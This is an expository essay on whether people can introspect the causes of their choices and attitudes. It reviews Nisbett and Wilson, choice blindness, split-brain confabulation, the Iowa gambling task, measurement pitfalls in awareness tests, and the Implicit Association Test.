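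Ericsson and Simon therefore prefer to have people think aloud during a task, and they are strict about which reports to trust. If someone merely agrees that he solved a problem using subgoals, he could have said so without remembering anything. If he immediately names particular subgoals, and they fit the rest of his behaviour, it is hard to see how he could have done so without remembering them. They warn that people often have no such memory of their motives and reasons. Thinking aloud would have been a good way to learn which tools Maier's problem-solvers were considering, but it would not have revealed the effect of position on the shoppers unless they were thinking about position, which they apparently weren't.

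The third example concerns people who failed to help in an emergency. Bibb Latané and John Darley had students overhear what sounded like another student having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that four others were listening. In this and later experiments, Latané and Darley asked people, tactfully and bluntly, whether the presence of others had affected them. People persistently said that it had not.

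Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people have a strong motive to deny that something as trivial as the presence of other listeners decided whether they helped a person in distress. Some of the denials may also have been true. Nearly a third of the students who thought four others were listening went for help before the seizure ended, and 15 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener had not gone by then. The presence of others must have kept about half the students from going in that time, but the comparison doesn't show which students they were.

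### Getting cause and effect the wrong way round

In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly and enthusiastically, and the other half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while a majority who saw the cold version found them irritating.

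Nisbett and Wilson then asked some students whether their liking for the teacher had affected their ratings of these features, and asked others whether the features had affected their liking for him. Students who had seen the cold version denied that their dislike of him had affected their ratings, and said that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less. Students who had seen the warm version denied any influence in either direction.

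The cold-version students seem to have reversed cause and effect, but they may have been partly right. Once a student began to find the accent irritating, it could have made him like the teacher even less. The experimenters varied only the teacher's warmth, so they could show that disliking the teacher made students find his accent irritating, but not whether the accent then added to the dislike.

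People also reported influences that did not seem to exist. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. Afterwards the experimenter apologised to those students for the noise and asked whether it had affected their ratings of the film. Fifty-five per cent of them said it had lowered at least one rating, yet their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet. In a similar experiment, students read the scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read it with a description of the baby's messy crib, and 86 per cent of those said the description had made the scene more powerful, although it had made no detectable difference.

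These errors support the theory better than the denials do, because a person cannot have observed an influence that wasn't there. The belief that noise spoils films is an obvious source of the mistake. But an apology for the noise also suggests to a polite student what the answer ought to be, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that such expectations may have contributed. Students who watched the film out of focus were more accurate, since the poor focus had no effect and only 27 per cent of them claimed that it did.

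Sometimes the psychologists may have been the ones who were wrong about the cause. In 1970 Michael Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a dummy pill, saying it would make them alert and restless. The insomniacs reported getting to sleep 28 per cent faster, and Storms and Nisbett concluded that they had blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. The insomniacs explained the improvement by saying that an exam had gone well or that things were improving with a girlfriend, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pill. When Storms and Nisbett explained the theory, none of them recognised their own experience in it. Nisbett and Wilson treat this as a failure of self-knowledge. But Ronald Kellogg and Robert Baron repeated the experiment in 1975 and got the opposite result. If the pill did not help people in the way Storms and Nisbett supposed, the insomniacs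 were right to reject the explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson reply in advance that their argument does not depend on identifying the right process, because something about the treatment in an experiment must have caused the difference between the groups, and the participants never mention it. This is a good reply as long as the difference is real.

Their argument that people must be unaware of position effects, because otherwise people would correct for them, is weaker. People naming the ink colours of words in Stroop's task know exactly what is interfering with them, but they still hesitate and make mistakes.

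The near-total failure of Nisbett and Wilson's participants doesn't show how often people are wrong in daily life, since Nisbett and Wilson chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong in them. They were no better than the participants at predicting which influences would matter. They also point out that an influence can be necessary for a response without being the main reason for it, so people may often have been right to think that something else mattered more. And they say they have not shown that people could never observe the causes of their judgements. To show that, a researcher would have to tell people what to attend to, train them to do it, and then interrupt the process while it was going on.

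### Explaining a choice one did not make

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they rarely prove that any particular person gave a false explanation. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody was continuing the work of Nisbett and Wilson's paper, even though it was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. They proposed to continue it with a method they called choice blindness.

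The best-known version uses a card trick, which *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) describes in detail. An experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces and a participant points to the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the chosen one across the table. The participant picks it up and says why he chose it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter hides a second card behind each photograph and slides over the face the participant rejected.

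Johansson and his colleagues analysed 354 switched trials from 120 participants. Participants noticed only 46 of the switches (13 per cent) at the time. Including all those they identified afterwards, even doubtful cases, the total was no more than 26 per cent. Participants noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but they were no better at noticing switches between very different faces.

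Their explanations after an unnoticed switch were as detailed, confident and emotional as their explanations of real choices. One man, holding a photo of the woman he had turned down, said he liked her earrings. About 13 per cent of the explanations after a switch mentioned something that only the rejected face had. These are clear examples of confabulation, meaning a sincere explanation of one's behaviour that is not based on what caused it. But a further 11 per cent mentioned something that only the chosen face had, as when a woman holding a photo of a solemn face said she had chosen it for its smile. She was apparently remembering her real choice. Most of the other explanations, such as praise for the shape of a chin, would have fitted either face.

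The confabulators' sincerity now looks less certain. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the switch and don't say so. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and switched the chosen photograph on eight of thirty trials. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the switches as they happened. Before the researchers revealed the trick, they asked whether participants had noticed anything special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 described the switches. Participants later picked out 115 of the 138 switches they had not clearly reported at the time.

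Ten participants never mentioned a switch during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the switch was part of the experiment, and eight admitted they had made up reasons for the photograph in front of them. Someone who knowingly plays along is not confabulating, though a transcript of her explanation might look the same as a confabulator's.

The results were less clear when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, which are closer to the original materials. The 23 participants later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they had not reported. Their pupils widened after both reported and unreported switches, which Grassi and colleagues take as a sign that participants had noticed them. The widening isn't conclusive, because the body can respond to a mismatch that the person misses. For example, the typists in Logan and Crump's experiment slowed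 down after their own mistakes even when they thought they had made none.

Grassi and colleagues also caution that their findings may not fully apply to the card trick. In front of a live experimenter, people may be even more reluctant to say that something is wrong, or a good trick may persuade them that they misremembered. Other studies suggest that people's silence at the time is a poor guide to what they noticed or remember. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents detected about a tenth of the changes as they happened but more than half when researchers asked afterwards. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to justify their ratings of faces, and on three trials altered the rating by three points out of ten. People missed nearly 41 per cent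 of these changes, but when they tried to recall their original ratings after learning of the trick, they gave the false one in only 3 per cent of cases.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, tried something close to the training that Nisbett and Wilson had described. An expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had made some of their choices between faces. With this help, they noticed in 80 per cent of cases that the face they had chosen had been switched for another. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through particular mental acts. A simpler explanation is that people who dwell on a choice remember the face better.

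A person who caught every switch would have shown only that he knew which face he had chosen, and he might still be wrong about why. Grassi and colleagues have good evidence that people know more about their choices than the card trick suggested. But the experiment has no independent measure of what made one face more attractive than the other, so it can't show whether an explanation of an ordinary, unswitched choice is true.

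### A shovel for the chicken shed

In some patients with brain damage, researchers know much more about the true cause of their behaviour. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture shown briefly on one side of the patient's visual field reaches only the opposite hemisphere. The left hemisphere usually controls speech.

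In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager known as P.S. They showed a snow scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this explanation, had seen his hand point to the shovel but had not seen the snow scene.

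By Gazzaniga's count in 1983, P.S. was one of only five patients, out of 44 who had had the operation, with clear signs of language in the right hemisphere. His case is still a better example of confabulation than the stockings or the faces, because the experimenters knew what had prompted his left hand and knew that the speaking hemisphere lacked that information. He did not say he was guessing, and he showed no sign of noticing that he lacked any information.

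The case of P.S. shows that a person can give a fluent and sincere reason for an action without any access to its cause. The ease or confidence of an explanation is therefore not proof that the speaker observed the cause. But the surgeon had cut the connection that would normally carry this information, so the case does not show that everyone always explains their actions this way and is right only by luck. Similarly, if a man who has forgotten his breakfast sincerely describes the one he usually eats, it does not follow that nobody remembers breakfast.

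### Finding out what one thinks, or deciding it

Ten years before Nisbett and Wilson's paper, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn about their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. He used this to explain an experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith (1959), who paid students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a dull task had been enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task more highly, at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20. Festinger thought the badly paid students had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort of having lied for so little. Bem thought they had reasoned as an observer might, concluding that someone who praises a task for a dollar probably liked it.

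Some of the evidence in Nisbett and Wilson's paper fits well with the view that people infer their own states of mind. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on busing children to achieve racial integration, and a week or two later put them in a discussion with a persuasive student who argued the other side. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning that the answers would be checked. On average, those who had favoured busing recalled having been against it all along. They seem to have inferred their earlier opinions from their current ones.

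In a computer version of the choice-blindness task that Johansson describes, participants rated the attractiveness of the face they believed they had chosen. When they had not noticed a switch, they later remembered their original choice only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when there had been no switch. Believing they had chosen a face may have convinced them that they preferred it.

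Bem limited his theory to cases in which a person's inner cues are weak or ambiguous. A woman with a raging toothache knows she is in pain without having to notice that she is holding her jaw. The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He accepts that people have direct access to their sensations, mental images, feelings and inner speech, but he thinks they know their own judgements, decisions and intentions only by interpreting this material together with their behaviour and circumstances. They do this with the same ability they use to interpret other people. In his view, they don't notice themselves interpreting, so the result feels like direct knowledge.

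Carruthers cites another of Gazzaniga's cases, in which Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere and the patient got up to leave. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. As far as anyone can tell, this felt to him like an ordinary report of an intention. Carruthers's opponents usually say that people introspect some of their decisions and interpret only when introspection fails. Carruthers replies that his opponents should then be able to say when each method operates, and that the pattern of people's errors looks like what interpretation alone would produce.

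The evidence suggests that people report how they made a choice more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson expected. In *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several features and then reported how they had chosen. To check these reports, the researchers used computer models to infer each person's decision process from their choices. Accuracy varied a good deal, but many people were highly accurate. They were more accurate than informed observers, and more accurate than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

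Nisbett and Wilson would want to know whether these people could have given the same answers beforehand. They noted that clinicians and stockbrokers can report fairly accurately how they weigh evidence, and explained this by the rules they learn in training. Similarly, someone who knows that she always buys the cheapest thing doesn't have to observe herself doing it again to explain a purchase. Carruthers can accept the results too, because on his account people have private evidence about their decisions in their inner speech and images. This gives them a kind of privileged access, but they still have to interpret the evidence.

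Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), thinks this whole discussion treats people too much as spectators of themselves. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than searching her mind for a belief or reviewing her recent behaviour. She answers the question about her belief by making up her mind about the weather. Moran thinks people normally know their intentions in a similar way, by considering what to do, an idea close to Anscombe's. He contrasts this with a patient whose analyst convinces her that she feels betrayed by her brother. She may accept the evidence and be right about her feeling, but if she cannot see anything he did as a betrayal, she knows of the feeling only as she might know of someone else's.

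Moran's account explains why it would be odd for a woman to say that she *infers* she is going to the shop for milk, but it is less helpful about causes. When someone asks a manager why she turned down an applicant, she may review his qualifications, find them thin and say so. She thereby commits herself to treating qualifications as what matters, which nobody else can do for her. But she is judging the application as it looks to her now. If his accent put her off last week, she will not discover that by reviewing his qualifications.

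The same is true of the shopper with the stockings. She has authority when she says that she was looking for the best quality and did not treat being on the right as a point in a pair's favour. But the interviewer was asking whether the position had made a difference. To know that, she would need to know which pair she would have chosen if they had been in a different order, and she had seen them in only one.

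## How can an experiment show that someone did not notice an influence?

An experimenter who varies the order of the stockings for many shoppers can find out whether the order matters, even though each shopper sees only one order. To show that the shoppers did not notice its effect, the experimenter also needs a measure of what they noticed. According to Sher and Winkielman (2014), researchers usually compare the information that affects people's behaviour with what people say about that information and their use of it. If the two disagree, researchers infer an unconscious influence.

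Sher and Winkielman add that such studies are only as convincing as their measures of awareness, and that researchers on unconscious influence have a perverse incentive to measure awareness carelessly. A careless test misses things that people know, which makes them look unaware and gives the researcher a more exciting result, whereas in most research careless measurement makes an effect harder to find.

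### Ocean, moon and Tide

Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs. They had chosen some of the pairs to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, they expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these cues worked, raising the average share of students who gave the target word from 10 per cent to 20 per cent.

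The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs could have affected their answers, about a third said they probably had.

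To see how many students were wrong about this, suppose 100 students memorise "ocean-moon", 100 similar students do not, and the results match the average. In the cued group 20 students say "Tide", and in the other group 10 do. This suggests that about 10 of the cued students would have said "Tide" anyway. If the cue never stops anyone from saying "Tide", those 10 are all among the 20 who said it, and the other 10 said it because of the cue.

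The cue might put some people off, though. A student might think of "Tide", realise that the list had put it into his head, and say "Cheer" instead. If three students did this, only 7 of the 20 would have said "Tide" anyway, and the other 13 owe their answer to the cue. So at least half of the 20 said "Tide" because of the cue, whether or not it puts anyone off. (The real experiment was small, so its percentages are rough.)

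If all 20 deny that the cue affected them, at least 10 are wrong, but the data do not show which ones. If a third of them, about 7, say that the cue probably had an effect and the other 13 deny it, at least 3 of the denials are false, because no more than 10 of the 20 were unaffected. The 7 who admitted an effect might all be right, or they might all be among the students who would have said "Tide" anyway.

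Nisbett and Wilson doubted that the students who admitted an effect were aware of it. For each target word, they calculated an "awareness ratio" by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number who had been influenced. The estimate was the number of cued students who gave the target minus the number of uncued students who did. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent.

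This ratio compares two totals that may not include the same people. If 10 of the imaginary students report an influence, the ratio is 100 per cent, which looks like perfect awareness, but those 10 may not be the students who were influenced. The estimated number of students influenced is also a difference between two small counts, so one or two students can change the ratio a great deal. That estimate is too low if the cue put anyone off, so a ratio above 100 per cent suggests false reports but does not prove them.

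A ratio of 0 is more informative. If nobody reports an influence, then every student it affected failed to report it, whichever students those were.

### From the group to the person

Tom Stafford, a psychologist who wrote *The perspectival shift*, thinks that many experiments of this kind claim too much about individuals. In a summary on his blog, Mind Hacks, he argues that researchers find a cause by comparing two groups' average behaviour, then wrongly assume that each participant should have been able to report it. Someone rating how likeable a stranger is may be thinking about their conversation, her own mood and how much they have in common, but only the experimenter knows that some participants were holding a hot drink and others a cold one. Stafford says we might as well expect people to report the effect of having grown up in Europe rather than Asia.

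He is right about individuals, since a student who said "Tide" and denies that the cue affected him may be telling the truth. But if nearly everyone denies being affected, a difference between groups can show that some people failed to report a cue that changed their answer. This conclusion is harder to draw from ratings. If a hot drink raises the average rating by a tenth of a point, it may have changed a few people's opinions a lot, or everyone's very slightly. If it changed everyone's very slightly, people who don't mention the drink leave out hardly anything.

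The comparison with growing up in Europe also supports less than Stafford wants. It explains why people who have never experienced the alternative can't be expected to know about a cause, but they still don't know about it.

Researchers can learn more about what an individual noticed by having that person make many decisions. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), describe a study by Harries and colleagues (2000) in which general practitioners decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as those that lower cholesterol, for 130 imaginary patients. The doctors saw 13 pieces of information about each patient, such as age and cholesterol level. The researchers used the decisions to estimate how heavily each doctor had relied on each piece of information. Ten months later they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of such estimates, including the doctor's own, and asked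 which three seemed closest to how he or she decided. The doctors included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

So the doctors knew something about their own habits, though far from everything. People do worse when they have to *state* how much each factor matters to them. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, the importance they said they gave each factor correlated only 0.34 with the weight they actually gave it.

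### Not saying and not noticing

Stafford also notes that participants may notice an influence but not report it, because they have forgotten it, worry about sounding silly, or think it trivial compared with other influences. All three could have happened in the word-pair experiment. The students remembered the pairs, but one may have forgotten the moment when "ocean" made him think of "Tide". Another may have thought it a foolish reason for naming a detergent, or believed that his mother's laundry had more to do with it. About a third reported an effect when asked directly, so their earlier silence was not a denial. But a direct question can also give people an idea they did not have before.

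Newell and Shanks say that a good test of awareness must be reliable, relevant, immediate and sensitive. It is reliable if people's answers are not affected by things that did not affect their behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter. It is relevant if it asks about the information that actually guided them. It is immediate if it comes while they are acting, or as soon as possible afterwards. It is sensitive if it gives them the same reminders they had when they acted. The doctors' test was sensitive, because they only had to recognise their habits, but it was not immediate, because it came ten months later.

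A test of awareness can easily ask about something irrelevant to the behaviour. Many researchers concluded that the participants in Reber's letter-string experiments, who could not state the hidden rule, knew it unconsciously. Newell and Shanks reply that the participants may not have used the rule. Later experiments suggest that people can judge new strings by comparing them with strings they remember, or by using simpler rules of their own. If the participants did this, asking them for the hidden rule tested them on something that did not guide their judgements.

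Newell and Shanks also distinguish the information that prompts a decision from earlier causes of that information. Suppose a diner orders spinach because he thinks it is healthy, a belief he got from his mother, who told him it was full of iron. He may have forgotten her advice and still be right about why he ordered spinach. Newell and Shanks say it would be wrong to call her advice an unconscious influence on his decision. They treat the stockings similarly, because the position of a pair affected only the order in which shoppers examined the pairs.

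A test can be relevant to one claim about unawareness and irrelevant to another. The diner does know his reason for choosing his food, but he does not know that it came from advice he was given as a child. He is therefore a good example for a researcher who wants to know whether people realise that childhood advice still affects what they eat, because he does not realise it.

### What people say and what they can guess

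Psychologists use two kinds of test to find out whether a person is aware of a stimulus. In a subjective test, they ask her whether she saw it, or how confident she is. This test is based on the idea, set out in *Unconscious knowledge*, that a person's knowledge is unconscious if she does not know she has it. In an objective test, they make her choose between answers, such as a cross and a circle, even if she says she is guessing. They count her as unaware only if she does no better than chance.

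People with blindsight are unaware by the subjective test, but they guess too well to be unaware by the objective one. Anyone who thinks blindsight is a clear case of unconscious perception should therefore hesitate to define awareness by the objective test. The subjective test has the opposite problem, since a cautious person who half-sees something may say she saw nothing.

The conclusion depends on which test of awareness researchers use. When Greenwald reviewed the evidence in 1992, researchers had little trouble showing that the meaning of a single word could affect people who said they had not seen it but whose guesses about it were better than chance. He thought the evidence for an effect was too weak to accept when people's guesses were no better than chance.

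Performing at chance on an identification test does not prove that someone saw nothing. Newell and Shanks cite an experiment by Pratte and Rouder, who suspected that people lose motivation when everything they have to identify is almost invisible. When the researchers mixed in some easier items, people identified more of the difficult ones, so the usual test would have classed some partly visible stimuli as invisible.

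Most everyday influences are in plain view, so testing whether people saw them shows little about whether they noticed the influence. The students saw "ocean-moon", for example. In such cases researchers have to test what people knew about a relation between things, such as whether one choice pays better than another.

### Four decks of cards

In the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994, a player turns over 100 cards, choosing from one of four decks each time. Two decks pay $100 a card and the other two pay $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. After penalties, the player loses an average of $25 a card from the $100 decks and gains an average of $25 a card from the $50 decks. Most healthy players gradually learn to prefer the $50 decks.

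In 1997 Bechara and colleagues interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. According to *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013), they classified players as having a "hunch" if the players could say which decks were riskier but not why, and "conceptual" knowledge if they could also explain why. On average, players got a hunch after about 50 cards, and nobody had one before 30. Bechara and colleagues claimed that players began making good choices before they had a hunch, guided by unconscious emotional reactions. Their evidence for these reactions was that players came to sweat slightly more before choosing from a bad deck.

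Newell and Shanks point out that the players' preference for the good decks before they had a hunch was not statistically significant. Two direct replications found no such preference at all. The bad decks also had few penalties near the top, so choosing them early was often sensible given what the player had seen.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) thought that players knew more than Bechara's questions had revealed. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022), they considered the open-ended questions too vague. They asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating, and estimate what they would win or lose over ten cards. They also asked players which deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game. After 20 cards, 80 per cent of players gave their highest rating to a good deck, and 85 per cent chose a good deck for the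 rest of the game.

Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2007) tried to measure awareness without asking questions. Players bet either £10 or £20 on every card, and the researchers assumed that players who knew they were choosing well would bet more. Players preferred the good decks after about 40 cards but did not bet more on them until about card 70. Newell and Shanks reply that people who have some idea which decks are good may still bet cautiously because they dislike losing money. When Konstantinidis and Shanks removed this problem, players' bets closely matched their choices.

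| What researchers measured | When it first distinguished good decks from bad |
|---|---|
| Answers to detailed questions | By card 20 |
| Choice of deck | About card 40 |
| Answers to open-ended questions | About card 50 |
| Size of bet | About card 70 |
| Sweating before a choice | About card 80 in one study and card 30 in another |

On these figures, players could tell which decks were good before they began to prefer them, so it is hard to argue that they chose well before they knew why. But a player who can rate the decks at card 20 may not have used those ratings to choose. The questions may even have prompted him to compare the decks for the first time. Maia and McClelland's result removes the main evidence that unconscious knowledge guided the players, but it does not prove that conscious knowledge guided them.

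McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, accept that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but they warn against concluding that decisions have no unconscious influences. In 2011, Dunn and others had tested people on a modified version of the gambling task, with questions that met Maia and McClelland's standard. People learned to make good choices before they could say what they had learned. The study was too small to settle the matter, but it shows that strict tests of awareness don't always detect knowledge before people start choosing well.

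### Who counts as aware?

Other researchers have asked whether a person can come to like something because of what it appears with, without noticing the pairing. Psychologists call a change in liking that results from such pairings evaluative conditioning. Michael Olson and Russell Fazio (2001) studied it with a surveillance task, in which people watched a stream of words and pictures for particular targets. One unfamiliar cartoon character repeatedly appeared with pleasant words and pictures, and another with unpleasant ones. Olson and Fazio excluded everyone who reported noticing this, and the remaining participants still preferred the character that had appeared with pleasant words and pictures.

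In 2021 researchers from several laboratories published a replication with 1,478 adults. They also found a small preference when they used Olson and Fazio's rule to exclude participants who were aware, which would suggest that the rest had formed attitudes without awareness. The preference disappeared when they used any of three other rules for deciding who was aware.

Ferguson, Corneille and their colleagues (2022) reanalysed these data and judged that the original measures of awareness were not reliable or valid enough. When they separated people who were fully aware, partly aware and fully unaware, they found that the apparent unconscious effect came from partly aware people whom the original researchers had counted as unaware. Their Bayesian analyses, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, did not clearly support an unconscious effect under any rule, and most of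 them strongly favoured no effect.

### The people with a score of zero

Even a stricter rule may not solve the problem. Pupils who get every word wrong in one spelling quiz will probably do better as a group in the next, because some of them were unlucky. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores on one measure to score closer to average on another, unless the two measures agree perfectly. Similarly, the people who score zero on a test of awareness may include some who knew something but guessed badly or misunderstood a question. There is no reason to expect them to be as unlucky on the test of performance.

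Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, demonstrated this with 200 imaginary people. Each had a score for awareness and a score for performance, such as how much a hidden cue sped up their responses. Zero meant no awareness on the first scale and no effect on the second. The scores correlated at 0.28, and the average performance score was 101. When Shanks selected only the people with awareness scores of zero or below, their average performance was still 64 (95 per cent interval 43 to 85). A researcher with these results might well report a large unconscious effect.

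The size of the regression follows from a simple formula. If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a score is above or below average, and *r* is the correlation between the two measures, then

predicted *z* for performance = *r* × *z* for awareness.

The least aware quarter of Shanks's imaginary people were 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness. The formula predicts they were only 0.28 × 1.3, or about 0.36, standard deviations below average in performance. If nearly everyone performs well above zero, people only slightly worse than average will be above zero too.

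Some of the selected people may still have been unaware. But a model in which the same knowledge affects both scores, each with some random error, produces the same pattern, so the pattern can't show that separate, unconscious knowledge exists.

Researchers often make this kind of selection. Yaron and colleagues (2023) give the example of a test on which guessing would produce 50 per cent correct answers, and researchers exclude only people who score above 65 per cent. Someone who could partly see the stimulus and scored 60 per cent would count as unaware. Other researchers count people as unaware if their scores are not significantly better than chance, but Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, point out that such a result is not evidence that people were unaware.

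A group's score can mislead in the same way. Shanks describes an analysis of 67 experiments in which people learned, apparently unconsciously, to find an object faster in arrangements they had seen before. None found statistically significant awareness of the repeated arrangements. When Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks combined the results, they found a small but reliable amount of awareness (d = 0.16), which the average experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting.

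One remedy Shanks recommends is to use two independent tests of awareness. If a group selected as unaware on one test scores above chance on the other, some of its members were aware. Leganes-Fonteneau and colleagues suggest counting people as unaware only when a Bayesian analysis gives positive evidence that they lack the knowledge. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin disputed Shanks's conclusion about how serious the problem is in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* (2022) is a reply to them.

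Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2025) show that keeping only the trials on which people say they saw little does not avoid the difficulty, because those people may still have been quite able to tell the stimuli apart. They recommend looking for conditions that affect awareness and performance differently, which does not require anyone to be completely unaware.

Tests can also make unconscious effects look smaller than they are. *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues, 2023) examines a common test in which people recall whether something appeared with a pleasant or an unpleasant picture. Suppose a woman who is afraid of dogs sees a stranger with a cute puppy. She may dislike the stranger and correctly remember that he appeared with something she found unpleasant. But the researchers class puppies as pleasant, so they mark her answer wrong and count her as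 unaware. Her dislike then counts as evidence against an unconscious tendency to like the stranger.

Ingendahl and colleagues corrected for this by taking people's feelings about the pictures into account. In four experiments with 502 people, they still found no evidence that attitudes had formed without awareness of the pairings. This is better evidence than another null result from the old test would have been, because the old test was biased against finding such attitudes.

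However, "aware" in these experiments means only that people remembered which things had appeared together. A woman may remember that she met a man while he was walking a puppy without knowing that this is why she likes him. To show that she didn't notice the influence, a researcher would have to ask her whether the puppy affected her opinion, as Nisbett and Wilson asked their students about the effect of the word pairs.

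## Are people unaware of the attitudes that indirect tests measure?

A woman who has forgotten how she came to like a man can still say that she likes him. Many psychologists have thought that people can't always report even their attitudes, especially prejudices. Their evidence came mainly from indirect measures, in which researchers infer an attitude from how someone performs a task, without asking about it. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998.

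### How the test works

In an IAT, words and pictures appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts them with two keys as fast as she can. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) give the example of a test about age. In one round, young people and good words share a key, and elderly people and bad words share the other. In another round, young people share a key with bad words, and elderly people share one with good words. If she is faster in the first round, researchers infer that she associates young people with good things more strongly than she does elderly people.

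Suppose she takes 700 milliseconds on average in the first round and 800 in the second, and her response times have a standard deviation of 250. Her score, *D*, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

*D* = (800 − 700) / 250 = 0.4

Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for the fact that some people's times vary more than others'. Someone whose average times differ by 150 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 500 milliseconds, scores 0.3. By convention, a score between −0.15 and 0.15 counts as little or no preference.

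The woman may know what she thinks of elderly people, even though nobody asks her during the test. Similarly, a patient may have felt feverish all night before a doctor discovers the fever with a thermometer, without asking any questions.

IAT scores correlate only weakly with questionnaire answers, typically between 0.20 and 0.29. Researchers took this as another reason to think that people were unaware of these attitudes, but the weak correlation could also have other explanations. The woman may know that she prefers young people and not want to admit it. Or she may feel the preference, think it unfair, and report the opinion she holds on reflection. Some questionnaires also measure something different, such as beliefs about how much discrimination there is in society, while the IAT measures responses to faces.

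Random error weakens the agreement further. If the IAT has a reliability of 0.7 and the questionnaire 0.8, two measures of the same attitude would correlate at only √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. According to *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures*, some research suggests that the race IAT and questionnaires measure the same underlying attitude. If so, their imperfect agreement isn't evidence of a second, hidden attitude.

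### Source, content and impact

In 2006 Bertram Gawronski, Wilhelm Hofmann and Christopher Wilbur reviewed the evidence separately for source awareness (knowing where an attitude came from), content awareness (knowing that one has it) and impact awareness (knowing what effects it has).

They concluded that people sometimes don't know the source of an attitude, but that this is no more typical of indirectly measured attitudes than of self-reported ones. The manager may still report that she dislikes an accent after forgetting the schoolmaster who taught her to dislike it. Her forgetting also doesn't show that she acquired the dislike without noticing, and the experiments on evaluative conditioning give little reason to think that people often acquire attitudes that way.

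Gawronski, Hofmann and Wilbur found no evidence that people lack content awareness of the attitudes that indirect tests measure. They did find evidence that, under some conditions, people don't know that these attitudes affect their thinking.

An experiment by Kurt Hugenberg and Galen Bodenhausen (2003) shows how people could miss an attitude's effect on what they see. White participants watched films in which a face gradually changed from hostile to friendly, and pressed a key when they no longer saw hostility. Those with more biased IAT scores saw it last longer on Black faces, but not on White ones. Someone who sees anger in a face will naturally think they are responding to the anger, even if their own attitude made the face look angrier. They could knowingly dislike a group and still miss this effect. But a correlation between two sets of scores can't show whether they missed it. Gawronski's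 later review with Corneille was more cautious about impact.

### Predicting one's own score

Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) tested content awareness by asking people to predict their scores on five IATs before taking them. Three of the tests compared White people with Black, Asian or Latino people, one compared celebrities with ordinary people, and one compared children with adults. For each test, participants saw pictures of the two groups and predicted on a seven-point scale which group they would respond to more positively, and by how much.

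The correlation between each person's five predictions and their five scores averaged 0.54 across participants, with a median of 0.67. The predictions were accurate whether the researchers described the test as a measure of true attitudes or of associations learned from the culture.

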